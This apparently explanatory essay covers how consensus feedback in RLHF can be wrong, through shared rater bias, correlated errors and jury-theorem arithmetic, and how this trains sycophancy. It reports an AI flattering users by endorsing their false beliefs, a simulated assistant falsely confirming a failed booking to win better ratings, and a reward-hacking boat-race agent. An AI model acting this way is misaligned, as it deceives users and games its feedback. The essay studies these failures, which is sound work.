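# When the majority of evaluators is wrong: consensus feedback and ground truth in reinforcement learning

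## Learning from evaluators, and what it means for them to be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, nowadays usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. People compare the system's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Some developers use another model as the judge instead, so "evaluator" here means either a person or a model. Evaluators can agree with one another and still be wrong, and the system then learns to give the answer they approve of instead of the correct one. Hiring more evaluators does not always fix this.

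Suppose a user writes that veins look blue because the blood in them has lost its oxygen, and asks for a comment. One response agrees and explains the point fluently. Another corrects the user, explaining that blood low in oxygen is dark red and that the blue comes from the way skin scatters and absorbs light. Five raters compare the two without looking anything up, and four prefer the response that agrees.

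That vote is invented, but its setting comes from a real study. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) collected 266 misconceptions, including the one about blue veins, and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one agreeing and one correcting. Five workers judged each pair and were told not to check facts elsewhere. The blue-vein claim is in the hardest of eight groups, ordered by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave to each claim being true. The workers mostly preferred the correction, though less reliably on the harder items, so a four-to-one vote for the wrong answer is possible but not typical.

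### From judgements to a trained model

A policy is a rule for choosing an output in each context. For a language model, the context is the prompt and any earlier conversation, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. A reward is a number that scores a response in its context. In chess, the reward is easy to define by whether the player won. Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a good explanation of why veins look blue, so developers estimate it from comparisons between responses.

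*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, an aggregation rule such as majority vote combines their rankings into a single verdict, the consensus. Developers then train a reward model, which can score any output, including ones no annotator has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the rankings, but they start from the same judgements.

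When the evaluator is a model, only the start of the procedure changes. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model is usually given a text and, for example, two summaries of it, and completes a line naming the preferred one. The paper cites an estimate that this costs about a tenth as much as human ranking.

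The reward model rests on a simple statistical assumption, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out. The probability that people prefer response *y* to response *z* depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In the common Bradley–Terry version,

P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*y*) − r(*z*))).

Training fits rewards that make the observed votes likely. If four of five raters prefer the agreeing response to the correcting one, the best fit gives the agreeing response a reward about 1.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 4). The formula has no term for whether the raters were right. If the developers take a majority vote before fitting, they also discard the one dissenting vote.

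In the reinforcement learning step, developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, a copy of the model from before this step. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A weaker penalty means more optimisation pressure. Best-of-N selection applies similar pressure without retraining the model. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the reward model has no influence, while at N = 32, a setting Sharma and colleagues used, it determines which of 32 responses the user gets.

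### Truth, bias and noise

How can a pool of judgements go wrong? Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the score from each evaluator as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise.

The learning system receives only a total score, which is the sum of the true reward, noise and bias. The true reward, or ground truth, is the quantity the score is meant to measure. Noise raises the score on some occasions and lowers it on others, and averages to zero. Bias shifts the score in the same direction every time the evaluator meets the same kind of case.

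A made-up example based on the blue-vein question shows why the difference matters. Suppose the correcting response deserves 7 out of 10 and the agreeing response deserves 4. Noise shifts every rating by at most one point. In the last column, raters 1 to 4 also believe the misconception, which adds 5 points to their ratings of the agreeing response.

| Rater | Correcting response | Agreeing response, noise only | Agreeing response, noise and bias |
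|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 4 | 8 |

With noise alone, no single rater can be relied on to give the exact score, but the mean scores equal the true values. I chose noise that cancels exactly, whereas real noise cancels only roughly. With the bias, the agreeing response wins 8 to 7 on the mean, 9 to 7 on the median, and by four votes to one.

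More raters from the same population will not correct a bias they share. Suppose the bias moves the expected score from 4 to 8, and the noise is independent from rater to rater with a standard deviation of one point. The mean of five scores then typically differs from 8 by about 0.45 points, and the mean of five hundred by about 0.045. Both means are still about 4 points above the correct score.

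An evaluator's bias does harm only when it favours one response over another. A rater who adds 5 points to every response doesn't change their order, and a comparison records only the order.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error more finely, borrowing from survey research and psychometrics. Its model has separate components for the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. In one example, two annotators judge the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, and both make the same mistake. In another, a single annotator labels a true statement about Venus correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Averaging handles errors like the one about Venus well. Stable tendencies cancel only if the pool contains annotators who lean in opposite directions, and a difficulty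 that misleads everyone in the same way does not cancel at all.

### Truthful, sycophantic and adversarial evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley sort evaluators by the shape of their bias. A truthful evaluator has a bias close to zero but can still be noisy.

A sycophantic evaluator rewards whatever the learning agent already favours, regardless of its true value. Formally, the bias is proportional to the policy, so an action the agent takes often gets more extra reward than one it rarely takes. In language-model research, by contrast, "sycophantic" describes an assistant that flatters the user. The paper's experiments are simpler than its formal definition. In one, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid containing a goal, some lava and a "candy" square. The candy's true reward is −0.1, but 80% of the evaluators report +10 for it, whatever the agent favours.

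An adversarial evaluator has a bias of roughly −C times the true reward, where C measures the strength of the bias. The true reward plus this bias is then (1 − C) times the true reward, so the ranking flips only when C is greater than 1. At C = 2, the true rewards of 7 and 4 for the blue-vein responses become −7 and −4, and the agreeing response scores higher. At C = 0.5, they become 3.5 and 2, which preserves the correct order.

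Ghasemi and Crowley use "adversarial" to include evaluators who aren't malicious, such as lazy annotators who reward shortcuts. In their example, a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward as fast as it can, but 80% of its evaluators give it lower scores the faster it moves. Those evaluators reward standing still, which is easy to learn.

### "Dogma 4"

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the feedback signal as ground truth supplied by the environment, an assumption they call "Dogma 4". The first three dogmas come from *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, in which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticised the field's focus on environments over agents, its view of learning as finding a solution and then stopping, and the hypothesis that maximising reward can express every goal. None of these concerns where the reward comes from. (Ghasemi and Crowley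 list a different three when they cite that paper.)

The paper switches between two versions of the new dogma. In the strong version, observed reward equals true reward for every state and action. This fairly describes a physics simulator, but hardly anyone who has worked with human raters believes it of them. The weaker version allows for noisy feedback but assumes that the errors cancel. The weaker version is the one worth criticizing, because anyone who averages ratings and trusts the result relies on it.

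Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already distinguished true reward from observed reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, and pointed out that the observed reward might be a biased estimate. Their example was an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could earn points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Their model has a single reward signal, which may be corrupt in some states. Ghasemi and Crowley add multiple evaluators, each with a separate bias, so most of them may be wrong at the same time.

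### Divergence region, latent regret and sycophancy

Evaluators who are wrong about veins may still be reliable on arithmetic. The divergence region is the set of contexts in which the consensus ranks a worse action above a better one. For the biased raters above, it includes the blue-vein prompt but presumably not "what is seven times eight?" A follow-up paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), uses a closely related idea called the "decoupling region".

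Latent regret measures how much true reward the errors lose. It is the true reward of the best available action in each context minus the true reward of the action the policy chose, summed over time. Choosing the agreeing response in the blue-vein case loses 7 − 4 = 3 points. If 2% of prompts are like that one and the policy is right everywhere else, it loses about 60 points over a thousand prompts and about 600 over ten thousand. Regret on the observed scores would be zero, since the policy always picks the response with the higher consensus score, so the model would look perfect to developers who watch only those scores. To compute latent regret, they need another source for the true rewards, which is why some remedies rely on spot checks.

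Sycophancy has a narrower meaning as a property of the trained model. Shapira and colleagues take prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average degree to which its responses endorse that belief. A model that endorses the user's error on 30 of 100 such prompts scores 0.3. If a model gets veins wrong when the user has signalled no opinion, the error reflects a lack of competence and does not count as sycophancy. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count either. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) stress this last point in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, because a measure that counts all agreement as sycophancy penalises a model for confirming true statements.

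### When there is a truth to be wrong about

All these definitions assume that a true reward exists. That assumption is safe enough for a question like the colour of veins, but it is doubtful for much of what raters judge, and in those cases it is not obvious what a "wrong majority" would be.

Coyne suggests asking what standard, if any, makes an answer correct. Whether a medication dose is correct does not depend on anyone's opinion, and raters supply evidence about it. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the raters' views are evidence of the community's views. A majority of raters can still be wrong, for example if five young raters approve a lyric that most of the community finds offensive. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and Coyne would mostly leave it to the designers. If the raters' job is to apply the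 designers' taste, they are wrong when they depart from it.

Political controversies are harder. Who won the 2020 US election is a matter of fact, but Coyne argues that a representative public should have the authority to decide whether an assistant takes a stance on it or declines to answer. Such a vote can be unfair, for example because the panel was unrepresentative or because it trampled a minority, but it makes little sense to call it false.

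Raters can therefore disagree for more than one reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is right, much of the disagreement a developer might average away as noise comes from people wanting different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that when several views are valid, pooling them determines which ones reach the learning system. Chew and colleagues allow for such differences in a second version of their model, where the true label may differ between annotators.

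Instructions to raters often leave the standard undefined. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise Anthropic researchers who wrote in 2022, about "helpful" and "harmless", that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". It is hard to show that a majority is wrong about a word that nobody defined. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade a model's agreement, they handle this problem by classifying each claim as refuted by the evidence, merely unsupported, disputed among experts, religious or value-based, or a personal experience that no outsider can check.

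A single comparison can also mix the two sorts of question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers as an error in the data, but treats a split between users who want detail and users who want brevity as ambiguity in the preference itself. Both could have affected the blue-vein vote. Perhaps three of the four raters believed the misconception, and the fourth knew better but found the correction curt. The reward model would receive four identical votes. Coyne proposes collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, because even "helpfulness" combines correctness with things like length and coherence. The fourth rater could then mark the correction as accurate and the other response as better written.

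## When the majority of evaluators is wrong

The mathematical case for pooling judgements on questions of fact goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved his jury theorem. The theorem concerns a group choosing by majority vote between a correct and an incorrect answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members err independently, the group's accuracy rises towards 100% as it grows. By the same arithmetic, adding members makes the group less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong than right.

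### The jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions of the original theorem. There are exactly two options, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same accuracy, which is above one half. Voters don't influence each other, and no outside factor influences them all.

Suppose 11 evaluators compare the two blue-vein responses, and each has a 60% chance of preferring the correction. The majority prefers the correction if at least six evaluators prefer it. Adding up the probabilities of six through eleven correct votes gives about 75%. If each evaluator has only a 40% chance of being right, the same sum gives about 25%.

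| Evaluators | Majority correct if each is 60% accurate | Majority correct if each is 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

The theorem gives no reason to expect evaluators to be right more than half the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, for independent voters, the favourable outcome is a priori very unlikely unless the more rational voters get extra weight. Developers need not rely on a priori estimates, because they can learn something about their evaluators' accuracy by testing them. But a good average test score does not establish that evaluators are more likely than not to be right on any particular question.

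The assumption that all evaluators are equally accurate is the easiest to drop. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites proofs that the majority in a large independent group still approaches certainty if the group's average accuracy is above one half. In small groups, average accuracy is a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. Three evaluators who are each 70% accurate give a correct majority 78% of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that a panel with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 10% has the same average but is never wrong, because the two perfect evaluators always outvote the third. Adding evaluators can also lower the majority's accuracy. An evaluator who is 90% accurate does better alone than with two colleagues who are 60% accurate, because the majority of the three is correct only 79% of the time.

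### Population bias and sampling variation

The majority in a sample of 11 evaluators can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because most of the population is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors exactly. The paper studies models that train on the most common of their own sampled answers, but the algebra applies to any evaluators drawn independently from a population, as long as there are two possible answers.

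Take one prompt. Let B be 1 if the majority of the whole population is wrong about it, and 0 if that majority is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of a sample differs from the majority of the population. The probability U that the sample's majority is wrong is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

When B = 0, this reduces to U = V, so errors come only from samples whose majority differs from the population's. When B = 1, it becomes U = 1 − V, and the sample's majority is right only if it differs from the population's. For 11 evaluators, V is about 25% in both columns of the table, so the error is about 25% when individual accuracy is 60% and about 75% when it is 40%.

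For n evaluators of accuracy p, Wang and colleagues bound the sampling part:

V ≤ e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

The bound is loose for small panels. With 11 evaluators who each have a 40% or 60% chance of being right, it allows V to be as high as 80%, over three times the actual figure. But it falls exponentially as the panel grows, to about two in a billion with 1,001 evaluators. B does not depend on n. On a prompt where the population is wrong, a small panel's unreliability is useful, because the majority of five evaluators is right 32% of the time, compared with only 2% for 101 evaluators.

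As the number of evaluators per prompt grows, the error rate across a set of prompts approaches the share on which the population's majority is wrong. Suppose individual accuracy is 60% on 95% of prompts and 40% on the rest. The error rate is about 34% with five evaluators per prompt, 7% with 101, and 5% with 1,001, and adding more does not lower it further. A developer who had seen more labels improve the data for a long time could easily conclude that still more would remove the remaining errors.

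With more than two possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if fewer than half of evaluators choose it. If 40% choose the right answer and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. But when the most common answer is wrong, a sample of evaluators that happens to favor a different answer helps less than it would with only two options, because that answer may also be wrong.

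### Correlated errors

Evaluators who read the same websites or trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between two evaluators' votes is 0, one vote doesn't help predict the other once their accuracies are known, and if it is 1, they always vote alike. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

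For votes, *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives that smaller number from the variance of the average. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance is larger, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v divided by an "effective" number of voters gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At a correlation of r = 0.2, a panel of 11 evaluators is equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, and a panel of 101 is equivalent to 4.8. No panel at this correlation is equivalent to more than 1/0.2 = 5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a higher average correlation, 0.39, among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

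The same formula applies to scores. In the earlier example, independent noise left the mean of five hundred raters off by about 0.045 points. A correlation of 0.2 between the raters' errors raises that to 0.45, which is no better than the mean of five independent raters.

"Worth five" describes how closely the average vote clusters around its expected value. It does not determine how often the majority is right, which depends on what makes the evaluators err together. Suppose each evaluator is 60% accurate and every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Here are three ways that could come about:

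| Source of the correlation | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|
| On a fifth of questions everyone copies one source; otherwise all judge independently | 92% |
| A bell-shaped shared influence shifts everyone's judgement | 67% |
| Each evaluator separately copies the same leader 45% of the time | 60% |

The first row adapts an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy*. 20% of the time, everyone copies the same source, and the panel is only as accurate as that source, here 60%. The other 80% of the time, the panel is a large independent jury and practically always right, so its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92%.

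The second row uses a formula from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). Each vote in that model depends on the sum of a shared random influence and a private one, both normally distributed. With infinitely many voters, the remaining error is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between these sums. This correlation is higher than the correlation between the votes. Here, a vote correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31.

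The third row is the oldest of the three models, and Karge works out its correlations. Each evaluator copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as everybody else, any two votes have correlation π², so r = 0.2 means that evaluators copy the leader about 45% of the time. Then 78% of the evaluators are right when the leader is right, and 33% are right when the leader is wrong. The majority of a large panel therefore gives the leader's answer and is no more accurate than the leader alone.

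Five independent evaluators would be right 68% of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates majority accuracy by putting the effective number into a normal approximation, which also gives about 68% here. This estimate is close for the row with the bell-shaped influence but far off for the other two.

Even a little copying can make a large panel unreliable. According to Karge, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% if the correlation r stays below (Δ/(1 + Δ))², where Δ is the margin by which evaluators favour the right answer when judging alone. With a 60–40 split, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.028, a correlation few developers would notice.

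A majority can even be less accurate than its members. For example, five evaluators might all be right on a third of questions, while only two are right on each of the others, with every pair right equally often. Each evaluator is then right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 33% of the time. The correlation between any two evaluators is only 0.17. Braha and de Aguiar credit the economist Serguei Kaniovski with the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation together do not determine the majority's accuracy. He also calculated the best and worst cases. The best cases can involve negative correlation. For example, if three evaluators are each right two thirds of the time and no two are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right.

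A developer may know how accurate each evaluator is but not how their errors are related. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) addresses this problem by looking for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, that strategy uses one source and ignores the others. Most developers know a bit more than this and needn't be so cautious, but without examining how the evaluators' errors are related, they have no guarantee that a panel will do better than a single evaluator.

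Evaluators can also create the correlation by talking to each other. In a model by Braha and de Aguiar, a few committed leaders never change their votes, while everyone else starts out uninformed and repeatedly copies people at random. With five leaders for the right answer and two for the wrong one, a voter in a very large group is right 71% of the time and the majority 89% of the time. If the voters copied only the leaders, the majority would be right essentially always. In simulations with 501 voters, networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks with about the same average number of contacts. The model suggests keeping raters from seeing each other's votes, but it doesn't show that discussion is harmful in general, because nobody in it gives reasons or evidence.

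### Correlation and wrong majorities are the same problem

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule that covers all of these large-panel cases. As the panel grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared causes push the evaluators' accuracy below one half. If a shared cause lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the panel needs more evaluators to be as reliable as before, but if it lowers accuracy to 45%, the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be wrong.

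The prompt is itself a shared cause of evaluators' errors. Suppose evaluators are 80% accurate on nine prompts out of ten and 20% accurate on the tenth. They never communicate, and their votes on any given prompt are independent. But across the whole set, their votes have a correlation of 0.17 because they all struggle with the same prompts. A large panel is wrong on 10% of prompts, the share where B = 1 in the formula of Wang and colleagues. One can describe this panel as independent with a wrong population majority on some prompts, or as accurate on average with correlated errors, and both descriptions give the same 10% error rate.

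This helps explain an objection to jury theorems in general. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence, the two premises that most such theorems need, are in fundamental tension. On a single prompt, independence is plausible, but evaluators' chance of being right may well be below one half. Over many prompts, their average chance is probably above one half, but their errors are no longer independent. They conclude that unjustified premises underlie the claim that huge groups are infallible, but not the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. The earlier example with 34%, 7% and 5% error fits this conclusion, because the bigger panels were better overall but never got below 5%.

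### When the mean, the median and the majority vote fail

Evaluators often give scores instead of votes, and then the developer has to choose how to combine them. Suppose truthful evaluators score the right action D points above the wrong one, and biased evaluators score the wrong action b points above the right one. If a share q of the evaluators is biased, the right action leads on the mean score by

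(1 − q)D − qb.

This turns negative once q exceeds D/(D + b). The median and the majority vote don't depend on how strongly evaluators feel, so without noise they both switch to the biased evaluators' preference when the biased share passes one half.

| D | b | Mean tips at | Median and majority vote tip at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 50% |

In the first row, a single biased evaluator cancels out nine truthful ones. This is the worst case on a scale from 1 to 10 with D = 1, since no evaluator can favour the wrong action by more than 9 points. The second row is the blue-vein example, where four of the five evaluators were biased and every rule gave the wrong answer. At a biased share of 55%, the vote and the median would still have been wrong, but the mean would have been right.

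So the mean does badly when biased evaluators give the more extreme scores and well when truthful ones do. Ghasemi and Crowley's grid world contains both cases. If one evaluator in ten is biased and reports +10 for the candy square, the mean rises to 0.91, while the median stays at the true −0.1. For lava, the truthful score is −50 and the biased score is −1. With eight biased evaluators out of ten, the mean is −10.8, which keeps a good part of the penalty, whereas the median is −1. In their experiment, with 80% of evaluators biased, the candy's mean score was about 8 and its median was 10, and agents trained on either one went for the candy.

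If the developer collects only comparisons, each evaluator has one vote, D equals b, and the mean also flips at one half. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the comparisons on a single prompt likewise changes sign when the votes pass 50%.

The 50% figure holds only if truthful evaluators never make mistakes. If they are right with probability a, and biased evaluators are always wrong, the expected majority is wrong once the share of biased evaluators exceeds 1 − 1/(2a). This threshold is 44% when truthful evaluators are 90% accurate, but only 1/6, or about 17%, when they are 60% accurate. The opinion leader begins to control a large panel at the same copying rate of 1/6 (whose square is the 0.028 from before). The two thresholds match because someone who copies a mistaken leader votes just like a biased evaluator.

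### A simulated sweep of bias ratios

Ghasemi and Crowley simulated an agent that picked one of ten actions at each of 5,000 steps and received scores from ten evaluators. They set the number of biased evaluators to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and used 20 random seeds. The "consensus" method in this experiment appears to be Dawid–Skene, which estimates each rater's reliability from patterns of agreement, rather than a plain mean or vote.

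With two biased evaluators, the consensus method performed optimally. With four, it began to accumulate extra latent regret. With six, it failed, and its regret grew linearly. With eight, it did no better than an agent that averaged the scores, and with ten, no method could recover the right action.

One of their propositions predicts that the loss in true reward grows linearly. If the pooled score ranks a worse action first, an algorithm that learns the pooled score well will choose that action at nearly every step. After T steps it has lost at least T times the difference in true reward, minus a term that grows only about as fast as √T. Learning the pooled score better does not help, because the score itself ranks the wrong action first.

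Ghasemi and Crowley put the tipping point at 50% biased evaluators, but they didn't simulate that case. The collapse happened somewhere between 40% and 60%, so the threshold could be 50% or, for example, 44%.

They explain the early trouble at 40% by saying that the bias is large and pulls the statistical centre away from the true mean. This is a good explanation for a mean, which starts to favour the wrong action at 40% if biased evaluators favour that action 1.5 times as strongly as truthful ones favour the right action. Their list of experimental settings omits the size of the bias, so the sweep can't confirm the formula D/(D + b), let alone the 10% example.

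The explanation works less well for a method based on agreement, because large scores need not count for more. Ordinary mistakes by the truthful evaluators could cause the same early decline. With six truthful evaluators against four biased ones, one mistake by a truthful evaluator produces a tie and two lose the vote. If each of the six is right 90% of the time, they win only 53% of votes, tie 35% and lose 11%.

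## Why a majority can be right on average and wrong in some contexts

Suppose evaluators compare pairs of responses in two kinds of context. In 90% of contexts, each evaluator picks the better response 75% of the time. In the other 10%, the hard contexts, each does so only 35% of the time. Evaluators judge independently within each context. The developer can't tell the two kinds of context apart, so uses the majority vote in all of them.

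| Contexts | One evaluator | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90%) | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Hard (10%) | 35% | 15% | 0.1% |
| All | 71% | 88% | 90% |

Pooling 11 votes raises overall accuracy from 71% to 88% but lowers accuracy in the hard contexts from 35% to 15%. It also concentrates the errors in those contexts, which account for about 22% of a single evaluator's mistakes and about 73% of the panel's.

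Developers often have no correct answers to compare with, so they check how often evaluators agree with one another. Two evaluators with accuracy p agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement is therefore 62.5% in the ordinary contexts, where accuracy is 75%, and 54.5% in the hard ones, where it is 35%, for an overall rate of 61.7%. But evaluators who are right 65% of the time also agree 54.5% of the time, so a developer could mistake the hard contexts for ones where evaluators are right slightly less often than usual. If accuracy in the hard contexts were 25%, agreement would be 62.5% in both kinds of context, and measuring them separately would show no difference.

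How much this matters depends on how much harm the errors do. The average loss from a kind of context is its frequency, times the error rate there, times the loss per error. If an error loses 1 point in an ordinary context and 20 points in a hard one, a single evaluator's choices lose about 1.5 points per comparison and the panel's lose about 1.7, even though the panel is right far more often. The two losses are equal when an error in a hard context is just under ten times as harmful as one in an ordinary context. At the same error rate, a divergence region that covers 1% of prompts and loses 50 points per error does as much harm as one that covers half of all prompts and loses 1 point per error, but the smaller region barely affects overall accuracy.

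### The contextual social bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees a score only for the action it chose. In a contextual bandit, it first sees a description of the situation, called the context. Ghasemi and Crowley, in their follow-up paper on when to trust evaluators, add a panel of evaluators and call this a contextual social bandit. In each round, a context *x* arrives, the agent picks an action *a*, and every evaluator scores it. As in their earlier model, a score is true reward plus bias plus noise. The true reward lies between 0 and 1, and each evaluator's bias depends on the context and the action, so the same person can be honest about arithmetic but go along with the user on politics. They call this the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem. Most earlier work on corrupted feedback assumed that a source is good or bad everywhere, or limited the total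 amount of corruption.

An evaluator's trust region is the set of contexts in which the size of their bias stays within a chosen tolerance for every action. This doesn't exactly match the set of contexts in which they rank the actions correctly. With a tolerance of 0.1, an evaluator who adds 0.3 to every action is outside the trust region, even though this doesn't change the ranking. An evaluator inside the region can still reverse two actions whose true rewards differ by less than 0.2, by adding 0.1 to the worse action and subtracting 0.1 from the better one.

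The divergence region depends on how the individual evaluators' trust regions overlap. Suppose five evaluators are each trustworthy in 80% of contexts and prefer the wrong action in the rest. If their bad contexts never overlap, at most one evaluator is wrong at a time and the majority is always right. If their bad contexts coincide, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. The majority does worst when exactly three evaluators are wrong whenever any are, which makes it wrong in a third of contexts. A learning system that keeps one trust score per evaluator would record 0.8 for all five in every arrangement.

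Ghasemi and Crowley's term for the resulting failure is "Contextual Objective Decoupling". An agent with one global trust score per source learns a policy that departs from the ground truth in just those regions where biased evaluators dominate, and appears well calibrated on average. (They also prove that the evaluators' reports alone cannot reveal the problem.)

### Uneven expertise and shared misconceptions

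A rater who knows nothing about a subject and guesses is right half the time. Ignorance alone only adds noise, and even a few experts can make the majority right. Average accuracy falls below one half only if something misleads the people who don't know. For example, a rater who judges code by running it might judge medical advice by how confident it sounds, and choose wrongly when the better answer is more hesitant. If 30% of a pool are specialists who are right 90% of the time, and the others follow the misleading cue and are right 30% of the time, average accuracy is 48% and a large panel will usually get it wrong. Different people are the specialists on other subjects, so everyone in the pool can be an expert in something and have a good overall record.

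Sometimes the evaluator can't see what happened, and more expertise wouldn't help. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a simulated assistant whose booking tool returns an error. Another language model plays the user, who can't see the tool's output. The user tends to rate an honest report of the error badly and a false confirmation well. The same user's ratings would presumably be accurate whenever the booking went through.

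Raters who share a misconception can misjudge a response even when nothing in it is misleading, because they already hold the false belief. The error doesn't show in their ratings on other topics. Someone who believes that veins carry blue blood can rate answers about tax, grammar and football well, and can pass a screening test that doesn't cover veins.

### Pressure to agree

On contested topics, an evaluator may know better and still reward agreement to be polite or avoid a quarrel. Others have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct an opinion on the spot from whatever the context suggests, especially on questions of value. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The reversals don't establish which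 verdict was correct, but they show that the original majorities on those prompts depended on the least consistent annotators.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable responses in three collections of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF contains judgements by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and Community Alignment contains judgements by annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each response went along with the user, and separately flagged responses that endorsed or let pass a claim they should have challenged. The middle column below shows how often evaluators chose the more agreeable response minus how often they chose the less agreeable one. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, covers only pairs in which the grader flagged exactly one response.

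| Dataset | Preference for the more agreeable response | Choices that went to the flagged response |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | 50% |

In two of the three datasets, when only one of the two responses wrongly agreed, people chose it slightly more than half the time. Those percentages pool many different prompts, and people may have liked the flagged response for other reasons. The flags are also uncertain, since three AI graders agreed with each other only moderately. Still, a divergence region exists if a pool of evaluators chooses correctly less than half the time on even one identifiable kind of prompt.

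The averages hide large differences between kinds of prompt. On false or refuted moral and interpersonal claims, the preference for the more agreeable response was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When an Arena user had made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, the preference was −3.5, so users slightly favoured the response that pushed back. The effect of stakes differed between datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in the Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The Arena pattern is more worrying because the preference for agreement is strongest where mistakes do the most harm.

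Raters may mostly reward tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. A kind correction might therefore do well with these raters. But a reward model trained on such data could learn to associate reward with agreement, since a warm tone and agreement often occur together.

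### Who rates what

The last cause is that different people may judge different prompts. Suppose 20% of the population holds some misconception. A random panel of 11 will have a majority who don't hold it 98.8% of the time. But most people who write prompts asserting the misconception believe it. If they also do the rating, the raters' average accuracy on those prompts falls from 80% to nearly zero without any change in what the population believes.

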